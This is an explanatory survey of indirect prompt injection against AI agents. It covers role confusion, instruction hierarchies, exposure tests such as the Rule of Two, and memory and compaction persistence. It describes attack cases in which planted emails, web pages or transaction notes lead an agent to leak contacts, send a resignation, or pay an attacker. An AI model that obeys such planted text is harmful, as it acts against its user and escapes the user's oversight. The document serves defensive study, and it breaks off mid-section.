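# Prompt injection through external content in AI agents that can reach internal data: how it is defined, recognised and classified

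## How text from outside comes to steer an AI agent

Indirect prompt injection steers an AI system through the material it reads instead of through the person it works for. Someone puts instructions into a web page, an email or a shared document. An AI system later opens that material while doing a job for somebody else, and the instructions change what it does or what it tells its user. The writer needs no password and may never learn whose system read the text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the company's customers, compares the technique to phishing, except that the target is the software rather than a human reader.

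The systems at risk are agents, which are applications in which a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) chooses or carries out actions through tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a function that sends a message. The model itself only produces text. The application around it recognises some of that text as a tool call, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. How much damage an injection can do depends largely on the agent's internal resources, meaning the private data and systems it can reach on behalf of its user or its operator (the business that runs the application).

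### What the model reads before each step

A model starts each step with its training and whatever text the application gives it. That text is the context. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), write it as

$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is everything that arrives as data.

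The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the application's developers write in advance about what the assistant is for, what it should avoid and which tools it has. The data part is much more varied and includes tool results, web pages, retrieved documents and replies from other agents that the first agent has given part of the work. It also includes memory, the notes that some applications save from earlier conversations and add to the context later.

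The context grows as the agent works. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes this as a loop. The model generates a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, and the application appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until it generates a message that ends its turn. Only the system prompt and the request are there from the start, and nobody knows in advance who will have written the rest.

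### One session with an email assistant

Take an assistant that can read its user's mailbox, open the user's files, look up contacts and send messages. One morning the user asks it to summarise today's email. The session, which is one continuous run of the agent over which its context accumulates, goes roughly like this:

1. The application places the system prompt in the context, with a description of each tool. If the assistant has a memory, saved notes go in too.
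2. The application adds the user's request.
3. The model produces a call to the mailbox tool, asking for the messages that arrived today. Leaving memory aside, every word in the context so far comes from someone entitled to direct the assistant, or from the model itself.
4. The application runs the search and appends the result, say twelve emails in full. **Text from outside enters here.** Eleven of the emails are ordinary. The twelfth comes from a stranger who has added, below a routine enquiry, a passage meant for any AI assistant that opens it.
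5. The model runs again, now on the system prompt, the request, its own tool call and all twelve emails together. It produces either another tool call or an answer.
6. The loop continues until the model produces its final answer, and the user reads the summary.

The session can go wrong at step 5. Ideally, the model summarises the twelve emails and perhaps mentions that one of them contains instructions for AI assistants. But it may instead follow the stranger's instructions and leave something out of the summary or add something to it. Its next output may also be a call to the contacts tool, followed by a message to an address the user has never seen. Summarising the emails requires neither contacts nor outgoing mail, but the tools are available for the whole session, and a tool call prompted by a stranger's text reaches the application in the same form as any other.

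Text is "outside" if its author has no authority to direct the user's assistant, largely regardless of where the text is stored or who employs the author. A colleague's email is therefore external content, and so is a supplier's contract that has sat in the user's own files for a year. The stranger's passage stays in the context after step 5, so it is still present if the user then asks for a reply to one of the other emails. Damianakis and Psounis also list attacks that persist from one session to the next because the planted text has ended up in notes saved to memory.

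### Why nothing enforces a line between instructions and data

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a language model receives system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved content and even its own reasoning as a single continuous stream of tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits text into before a model processes it). By contrast, a person who reads a letter aloud to an employer does not usually mistake the letter for an order from the employer, because the letter and the employer's orders reach that person by different routes.

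Developers divide the stream into labelled roles, such as system, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool, and mark where each begins and ends. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony format lists separate special tokens for opening a message, separating its header (which names the role) from its content, and closing it. According to the Model Spec, the application sets the role, not the model, so the labels are generally right. The mailbox result in step 4, for example, carries a tool label. But the label is only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's response to it is learned. No separate mechanism stops text with a tool label from affecting the next action as a user's request would. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the same property makes agents useful, since any sequence of tokens in the context can in principle influence what comes next. An assistant could not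 summarise emails, for example, if they could not influence its output.

Older technologies had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who made the right sounds could control the switch. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in programs that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of command language, the database executes it. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database software then never treats that text as part of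 the command.

The name "prompt injection" comes from a comparison with SQL injection. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated told it to do something else. Willison (2022) proposed the term the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He observed that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, as careless programmers do with SQL commands, and he wished for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with those two inputs, and that text in the data input could still take it over. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models then used.

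The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since published a similar view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the centre in December 2025, David C attributes the error to how developers build applications. They combine their instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if there were a robust boundary between the two, which current models do not enforce. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, he says this is because models work by predicting the next token, and he sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection.

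Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much role labels matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the tags from the model's internal activations. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. For passages from one role, the classifier gave that role an average probability of 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in the tags of a different role. The result depended on how the text sounded, and the wrong tags made almost no difference.

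One conversation in one small model would be weak evidence by itself, but Ye and colleagues report similar results in other models. More importantly, they report a link between role confusion and behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it found the most.

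Agents do not obey every command they read. When Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a plainly planted command, most of the OpenAI models they tried (all from 2025) complied in 0 to 2 percent of runs, and gpt-oss-20b in 26 percent. A better disguised version of the same command raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent for every model. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist. It may identify the text as tool output, which it should not take orders from, and this would protect it whatever the wording. Or it may recognise a pattern from similar attacks in its training, which protects it only until the wording changes. They think current defences rely mostly on the second, and the higher compliance with the disguised command fits that view.

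### Whose instructions developers intend the model to follow

In place of an enforced boundary, developers train models to respect an order of authority. Damianakis and Psounis have condensed several companies' documents into tiers. They do not offer these as a standard, but the outline is fairly stable:

| Where the text comes from | Intended authority | In the email session |
|---|---|---|
| The model maker's fixed rules | Absolute | Nobody in the session can change them |
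| The model provider's system prompt | Full | Any standing text from the company that supplies the model |
| The developer's or operator's prompt | High | The assistant's job description |
| The user's message | Medium | The request for a summary |
| Tool results, web pages, documents, uploaded files, automatically saved memory, other agents' replies | None | All twelve emails |

OpenAI separates its own system messages from those of the developer who builds the application, while elsewhere "system prompt" often covers both. Companies also disagree about how much authority to give the model's own earlier output, which the Model Spec puts in the bottom tier.

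Even OpenAI describes the last row in two ways. In the Model Spec, tool messages have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and says that the model should follow lower-ranking instructions only where they do not conflict with higher ones. Read literally, the paper's rule would let an email direct the assistant to do anything that nobody had forbidden. The Model Spec's stricter wording is safer for judging cases, because the user who asked for a summary did not forbid the assistant to forward the contact list and had no reason to think of doing so.

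*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions the model should weigh and on whose behalf it should act, chiefly operators and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. The constitution gives the example of an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act on what its principals have asked. The same applies to harmless emails. If a colleague writes to ask for the budget file by Friday, an assistant summarising the email should report the request but not send the file.

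People often override the default of "none", however. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's AGENTS file, a text file of standing instructions for such assistants, even though the file reaches the model as a tool result. Under the Model Spec, the user has implicitly delegated authority to the file. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one of the Spec's examples, a user tells the assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki page, but someone has tampered with the page and added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The user did not mean to include that instruction, and the assistant can distinguish it from the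 intended ones only by using judgement about the task.

The wording of the user's request affects how easily hidden text can steer the agent. *Understanding prompt injections* warns against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. A request to summarise emails gives the agent no authority to act on them, but a request to deal with whatever they ask for gives it broad authority to do so, and an act clearly unrelated to the first task may look like part of the second.

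The order of authority is also an aim that models do not always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's models do not yet follow the Model Spec perfectly, and gives reasons that will not soon go away. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that do not carry over to new situations. The training has become more systematic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, OpenAI's 2024 version of the method had three levels of priority, and the 2026 version adds the developer as a fourth. Each exercise sets an instruction from a higher role against one from a lower role, and a short script checks which of them the model's response satisfies. This training raised a small model's score from 0.83 to 0.95 on OpenAI's internal test of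 conflicts between developer and user, but the score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. Training has strengthened the model's tendency to follow the higher role, but the model can still fail to do so, and a database that kept data out of its commands only 95 percent of the time would be considered broken.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Three terms overlap in ordinary use, and it helps to ask of each who writes the text and what it is supposed to override. (Formal definitions are a matter for deciding individual cases.)

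In direct injection, the user is the attacker and writes the injected text, which targets the developer's instructions. The attack usually harms the operator. Most early examples were of this kind. A recruitment company released a Twitter bot in September 2022 that replied to any mention of remote work, and members of the public quickly got it to say other things.

In indirect injection, an outsider writes text that overrides the user's request, and often the developer's instructions too, making the user a victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that people had until then assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Once applications began to retrieve web pages and documents, an attacker could leave text where a model was likely to find it and remotely affect other people's sessions. Greshake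 and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. They also foresaw attacks on an email assistant that has access to personal data, reads messages containing instructions and can send mail as instructed. The products they tested have long since changed, so the demonstrations don't show what works on a current agent. In the session above, as in the attacks they described, a stranger supplies text and the user's own software acts on it.

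Unlike prompt injection, jailbreaking targets the model's safety training, to get content the model was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override someone's trusted instructions. If a visitor manoeuvres a customer-service bot into recommending a competitor, that is an injection, even though the bot said nothing dangerous. A disguised harmful request sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. Some attacks are both, such as a web page whose hidden text leads an agent to produce forbidden content for a user who asked only for a summary.

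Pasted text does not fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. Suppose a user copies an article from a website into the chat and asks for a summary, without noticing that the article ends with a line telling the assistant to search the mailbox. The line arrives inside the user's message and is labelled as the user's. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by placement, which would make this a direct one, although their direct attacker is someone acting as the user. It is more useful to classify the case by authorship. The user did not write the line and does not want it carried out, so the case belongs with indirect injection. Similarly, under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should infer where the pasted material begins and ends, treat it as a quotation, and ask the user before doing what it says.

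## Checking whether an application is exposed

An application is exposed if an outsider's text could lead it to do serious harm, whether or not anyone has tried. This depends on which tools, accounts and stored notes the agent has, so a reviewer can judge it before anything goes wrong. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of programs that run agents on a user's own machine, describes each weakness by the outside text, the powerful operation it can influence, and the part of the program that ought to have blocked it. An exposure check covers the text and the operation. Whether the blocking part works depends on the particular safeguard.

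### What to list

A reviewer begins by identifying what the agent reads and who can write to those sources. For a browser agent, OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Reviewers can easily overlook a field that an outsider fills in within an otherwise reliable record. For example, a bank supplies the list of a customer's transactions, but whoever made a payment may have written its description. *Trident* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, therefore assumes that an attacker controls the free-text parts of any tool result, and treats every source as untrusted by default. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds a "supply-chain" category, which covers document collections that the agent searches and the model's training data.

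The next step is to list every internal resource the tools can reach, including those the usual tasks never use. A user who wants a summary of today's email has normally given the assistant access to the whole mailbox, including old messages about salaries or lost passwords.

The last list covers what the agent can change and what it can send, and it helps to record these separately. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's files, separates contact with external services from updates to state. State here means anything that persists after the run, including the agent's own memory and history as well as project files and configuration.

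Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that besides sending email, an agent can pass data to an outsider by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A tool that fetches web pages therefore belongs on the list of ways the agent can send data as well as the list of what it reads.

### Three published tests

Willison's post also contains the simplest test. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an external communication channel that could carry the data out. One tool can supply all three. Willison's example is the official connector between AI agents and GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. An agent using it could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that reveal what it found there.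 He also links to seventeen reports of such weaknesses in products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that could carry data out. But when users themselves connect tools from several suppliers, no vendor is responsible for the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this test. It holds that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session:

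- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session (Meta's term for a fresh context window), the agent should not work autonomously. It needs human approval of its actions or "another reliable means of validation".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes source and sink analysis, which comes from traditional security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs one of each. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer cannot expect the worker to catch every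 customer's lie, so it also caps refunds. A reviewer can apply the analysis by listing, for each source, the sinks the agent could use while text from that source is in its context. This produces a list of dangerous pairs, whereas the other two tests give a yes or a no.

The first two tests are easy to compare in symbols. Let $U$ stand for untrusted content, $P$ for access to private data, $Y$ for access to other sensitive systems, $E$ for external communication and $W$ for the power to change state. An agent fails Willison's test if

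$U \land P \land E$

and it fails the Rule of Two if

$U \land (P \lor Y) \land (E \lor W)$.

Any agent that fails Willison's test also fails Meta's, but not the other way round.

| | Willison's combination | Rule of Two | Source and sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is private data necessary? | Yes | No, any sensitive system will do | No |
| Which powers count? | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing state | Any that is dangerous in context |
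| What does the reviewer examine? | A set of tools | A session | Each pair of source and sink |
| Agent that reads all mail and can delete it but not send any | Passes | Fails | One pair: incoming mail and deletion |

The last row shows the main disagreement. Willison's test covers only data theft, which an agent cannot complete if it has no way to send data out. Such an agent can still follow an attacker's instructions to delete a mailbox.

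An agent that can send mail can do damage without leaking a secret. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a test case from OpenAI in which an agent scanning an inbox for a routine task came across planted instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. A rule against mailing unknown addresses would not have stopped that message, though it would prevent many data thefts.

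### The email assistant in six configurations

The assistant from the earlier example reads the mailbox, opens files, looks up contacts and sends messages. Meta's post discusses a very similar assistant and suggests three ways to make it comply with the rule, which correspond to the second, third and fourth rows below. The table assumes that the assistant has no memory and can do only what the table mentions.

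| Configuration | Property removed | Willison's combination | Rule of Two | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, sends to anyone | None | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Reads only material from trusted people | Untrusted input | Passes | Passes | Help with mail from strangers, such as new customers |
| Runs in a test environment with invented mail | Private data and sensitive systems | Passes | Passes | Any help with the real mailbox |
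| Sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft | Free external communication | Passes | Passes | Speed, and unattended replies to new contacts |
| Cannot send, but can delete and file messages | External communication | Passes | Fails | Sending replies |
| Can only read and answer the user | External communication and changing state | Passes | Passes | Everything except summaries and answers |

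Some configurations that pass this check still carry risks. Filtering by sender reduces the number of people who can write to the assistant, but a trusted colleague can still forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. Approval of drafts works only if the user reads them, and Meta warns of users who confirm blindly. In the last configuration, the application must also avoid loading images or offering links whose addresses the model has composed, because these can carry data out. Meta applies a similar restriction to a hypothetical travel assistant, which may open addresses from trusted sources but not ones it constructed itself. An assistant that can only read and answer may still give its user a false summary. Meta lists misinformation among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule does not address.

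The table also shows why people keep choosing the first row. An email assistant is useful mostly because it can handle messages from other people, use what the user already knows, and act on those messages, and each safer version gives up part of that.

Meta allows an agent to recover some of the loss by changing configuration partway through a session. An agent might start with the open web and no private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with communication turned off. It has all three properties over the whole session but never at once, and Meta reasons that an attack has to complete the chain from A through B to C. However, the web text is still in the context after the switch. If the agent can still edit internal records, it still has C under Meta's definition and a web page could lead to a damaging edit, so the switch has to turn off editing as well as communication.

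### Harm without private data

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered changes of state, which his own test had left out. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. That pair can do harm even if the agent has no access to private data. For example, a shop's agent that reads customer reviews and updates the public stock list may hold no secrets, but a planted review could lead it to mark every product as sold out. Willison added that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

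Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox (a sealed-off environment), for example, or in isolation from the systems a business runs on. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

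Ayzenberg's clarification answers the objection by treating the stock list as a sensitive system, so the shop's agent has all three properties and fails, as it should. But it also means that any agent able to change something important automatically has property B. For such agents, the rule tests only whether outsiders can write to the agent and whether it can change something important, which is close to checking for a source and a sink. A reviewer then has to decide which systems are important, with little guidance from the rule.

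Ayzenberg's wording also limits B to harm to the agent's user. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent acts on websites without the user's credentials. This keeps the user's accounts out of reach, but the agent could still fill in a stranger's contact form with abuse. Meta does not intend the rule to prevent spam, so a reviewer who cares about harm to third parties has to check for such harm separately.

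### Where a session ends

The Rule of Two counts properties within a session because planted text can steer a model only while it is in the context. Starting a fresh context should therefore end its influence, unless the agent carries the text over from the earlier context, as agents often do.

Memory is the most obvious route. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write the context at step $t$ as

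$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$

where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is external data, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history of interactions. An indirect injection enters through $d_t$. If the application saves some of that text, it comes back later as part of $h_t$, even if everything the agent reads in the later session is harmless. In earlier work on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, members of the same group planted text that entered a shared conversation history and then redirected cryptocurrency payments in other users' sessions.

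Patlan and colleagues also tested two web agents after telling them to treat web content as data. This stopped most simple injections from web pages, but the agents still followed false entries in their stored history or plans, up to three times as often as they followed comparable ordinary injections. The experiment is good evidence that agents rely on their stored history and plans. But the researchers wrote the false entries directly into storage, so it doesn't measure how easily an outsider could get text there.

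The email assistant can pass Meta's test in each of two sessions and still be exposed if notes carry over from one to the other. On Monday it reads all the mail and saves a few notes, but it cannot send anything. On Tuesday it reads no new mail, but the application loads Monday's notes, and the assistant can open the user's files and send messages. If a note repeats a stranger's instruction, that instruction enters a session that was supposed to have no untrusted input.

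mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's notes on Meta's post, asks whether C includes changes to the agent's own internal state. The researcher guesses that Meta did not mean this, but thinks it would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The Monday session shows why. Saving a note is a change of state whose effects appear only later, and loading it brings in whatever Monday's senders wrote. It is safer to count sessions that share a store as one session, unless the application can show that no external content reached the store. The same applies to files. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, note that an agent may be able to edit a project's instruction file, which the application then loads as a user message in the next session.

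Fei and colleagues mainly study a problem within a single long session. When the context approaches the model's limit, the application has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, and every time the application inserted the summary as a user message. External text that was first labelled as tool output could therefore reappear in a message labelled as the user's.

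One test of whether this matters used Progent, a program that reads the user's request, works out which actions it permits, and blocks the rest. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't permit one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent derives new permissions that allow exactly that payment. The new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 such episodes, but in none of 28 episodes where the identical summary arrived as a tool result, so the effect depended on where the summary was placed.

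A small model wrote those summaries. Stronger models usually flag planted instructions but seldom flag planted facts. Fei and colleagues also tested a case in which the user had already stated whom to pay and a planted notice gave a different account number. When the user then asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions derived from a stronger model's summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59 percent when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

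They also prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Consider any system that decides what to allow from the text alone, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it allows an action using an account number from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Then

$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the attacker imitates a legitimate record perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept the forgery exactly as often as the real thing. Only the application can know where text came from, and only if it makes a record when the text arrives and keeps it through compaction. Fei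 and colleagues propose doing this for the user's own messages.

An exposure check should not treat a context as fresh if it begins with a summary of the previous context. If the application has kept no record of where the summary's content came from, the reviewer should assume that the summary contains external content whenever the previous context did.

### A current consumer agent

OpenAI's dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The company opened them to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can watch an internet bill for unexpected increases, look for apartments across websites, or start a refund request once the user approves. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that dots can also send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

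Dots have every property in Willison's test. They read websites and connected apps, so text from many outsiders can reach them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that they will soon have their own email addresses, which could give outsiders another way in. Dots can also reach private accounts. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot can use saved logins with the user's approval. OpenAI says, according to the same article, that the model never sees the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password, but this does not protect what is in the account. The user approves a login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the website's session expires.

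Under the Rule of Two, a dot with these connections needs supervision, and OpenAI provides some, depending on the sink. Xcelcor reports that a dot should ask before a payment or a booking, and that the user has to take over to transfer money or change a password. With the recommended setting, the dot also asks before opening each new website. For other, smaller acts inside an account where the dot is already signed in, such as sending a message through a shop's contact form, much depends on the user's custom rules and on the separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) mentions both. OpenAI says its protections against planted instructions reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

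It is hard to say where a dot's session ends. A dot with a standing assignment is a background process, and Meta expected its rule to fit such processes badly because asking a human for approval may be disruptive or ineffective there. Users also cannot fully inspect a dot's memory. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and Xcelcor reports that users cannot currently view or delete a dot's memories one by one. Turning memory off stops the sharing but leaves what the dot already has. ChatGPT offers a summary of its memory, but OpenAI says the summary may not include every detail or source that the memory can draw on. OpenAI was more cautious in 2025, when it launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, with memory disabled. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists this among the product's safety measures.

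A user therefore cannot rule out that something a dot read on a website last month still affects it, and should assume that untrusted input is always present. The user can still limit what the dot can access and do. For instance, a dot that only looks for apartments does not need access to the mailbox, although without it the dot will miss a landlord's emailed reply.

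## Deciding what counts as a manipulation attempt

Once a reviewer knows that an application is exposed, the next task is to look at particular sessions and decide whether anyone tried to manipulate the agent. Researchers disagree about what to look for. Their definitions draw on six conditions:

- The agent read external content.
- The content contained an instruction.
- Its author had no authority to give that instruction.
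- Internal resources were within the agent's reach.
- The agent behaved differently because of the content.
- The difference did not serve the user task.

This list combines conditions from several papers and is not a standard. None of the definitions discussed below requires all six, and the same session can count as an injection under one definition and as ordinary work under another.

### An instruction in the data

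*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection in a way that several agent benchmarks have since adopted. The user's job, called the target task, consists of an instruction $s^t and some data $x^t$. An application joins the two and returns the model's response, $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$. A prompt injection attack modifies $x^t$ so that the application accomplishes an injected task, chosen by the attacker, instead of the target task. In the paper's example, a hiring manager uses a program to check whether an applicant has enough experience with a programming tool, and the applicant adds a line to the résumé that makes the program answer yes.

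*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) first paraphrases this definition as a data input that contains a prompt. A reviewer could apply this short version by reading the text alone, but it covers far too much because it omits the condition that the agent's task is replaced, which the paper restores later. Under the short version, a colleague's email asking for the budget file by Friday would count as prompt injection, and so would a recipe, because both contain instructions.

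The original wording has another problem when applied to agents, because it requires the injected task to be done instead of the target task. An email assistant can do both, sending the contact list to a stranger and then delivering an accurate summary. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if the response follows the hidden instruction, whether or not the model also follows the legitimate one. This criterion suits agents better because they often do several things in a session.

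The action an instruction requests also isn't enough to show whether it is a manipulation attempt. The position paper *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, July 2026) examines the injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that plant instructions where an agent will read them. One author went through all 45 tasks and, for each, thought of a routine situation in which a user would request the same action. For example, a user might ask to change the recipient of a recurring payment after a change in how the rent is billed. This doesn't show that such situations are common, but their existence is enough to rule out defining injection by a list of suspicious actions.

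### A different course of action

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, look at behaviour instead. Let $\tau$ be the trace of a session in which every tool result is benign, meaning the sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that come back. Let $\tau'$ be the trace for the same request when one tool result contains an injected instruction. Wen and colleagues count the session as an injection if

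$\Delta(\tau, \tau') > 0$

Here $\Delta$ stands for how far the two traces differ, whether in what the agent did or in what its tools returned.

Read literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. The contaminated tool result is itself an observation, so the two traces differ even if the agent ignores the instruction. Comparing only the actions makes more sense, but then the definition excludes some manipulation. In Wen and colleagues' model, the agent writes its final report after the trace has ended. If a planted passage leads the email assistant to leave something out of its summary without changing its tool calls, the actions are the same in both traces.

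The comparison can also be too broad. An agent that notices a planted instruction and stops to ask the user has changed course, and so has an agent that changes the oven temperature to follow the recipe. The formula does not distinguish these from an agent that sends data to a stranger. Wen and colleagues rely on the word "injected" to make that distinction, but they do not define it in terms of authority or the user's task.

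A reviewer usually has only the trace of the actual session and has to reconstruct the clean run. Because models are partly random, even two clean runs of the same request can differ.

### Who authorised the action, and for what

The March paper by Siu and colleagues starts from the observation that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on its context. They define the execution context at step $t$ as

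$C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory (the actions and observations up to this step), and $M_t$ is the agent's memory, which here includes the system prompt. $E_t$ is the state of outside systems, such as the contents of a shopping basket. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, chiefly users and system processes whose identity the system has verified. $G$ is a graph of which sources may access or influence which others.

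To judge an action $a_t$ in this context, Siu and colleagues assume five functions that always return the right answer:

- $H_p(p)$ extracts the objective of the user's prompt, which they write as $o_0$.
- $H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the trajectory serves that objective and 0 if it doesn't.
- $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the individual action serves it and 0 if it doesn't.
- $I(a_t, f, M_t, p, Tr_{t-1})$, the instruction attribution function, returns the inputs that functioned as instructions for the action, where $f$ is the model.
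- $L(x)$, the source attribution function, returns the source or sources of an input $x$.

Four security properties follow from these. The examples all concern a cooking assistant that can search for recipes and order ingredients.

| Property | When it holds | How the cooking assistant could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The objective is one the agent may pursue, and $H_{Tr} = 1$ | It starts looking at flight prices |
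| Action alignment | $H_a = 1$ | Asked only to suggest recipes, it searches medical records |
| Source authorisation | Every input that functioned as an instruction came from an authenticated source | It lets a recipe page choose the payment card |
| Data isolation | $G$ permits every flow of data from its source to its destination | It mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

Indirect prompt injection combines two violations. It occurs if some input $x$ returned by $I$ has a source $s$ in $L(x)$ for which

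$s \notin S_{auth,t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$

In words, an injection occurs when an unauthenticated source causes an action that does not serve the user's task. Siu and colleagues write the older definition in the same notation as $I \neq \{p\}$ and $H_a = 0$, so any input other than the user's prompt could be the cause. Their own definition also exempts other authenticated sources, so a system process can redirect the agent without this counting as an injection.

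Whether an instruction counts as authorised depends heavily on how finely $L$ separates sources. If $L$ returns only the bank as the source of a list of transactions, and the bank is authenticated, an instruction that a payer wrote into a payment description passes as authorised.

### The oven, the customer data and the payment card

Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, and the page says to bake at 350°F. The website is unauthenticated and its text determines the temperature. But baking at that temperature serves the request, so $H_a = 1$ and there is no injection.

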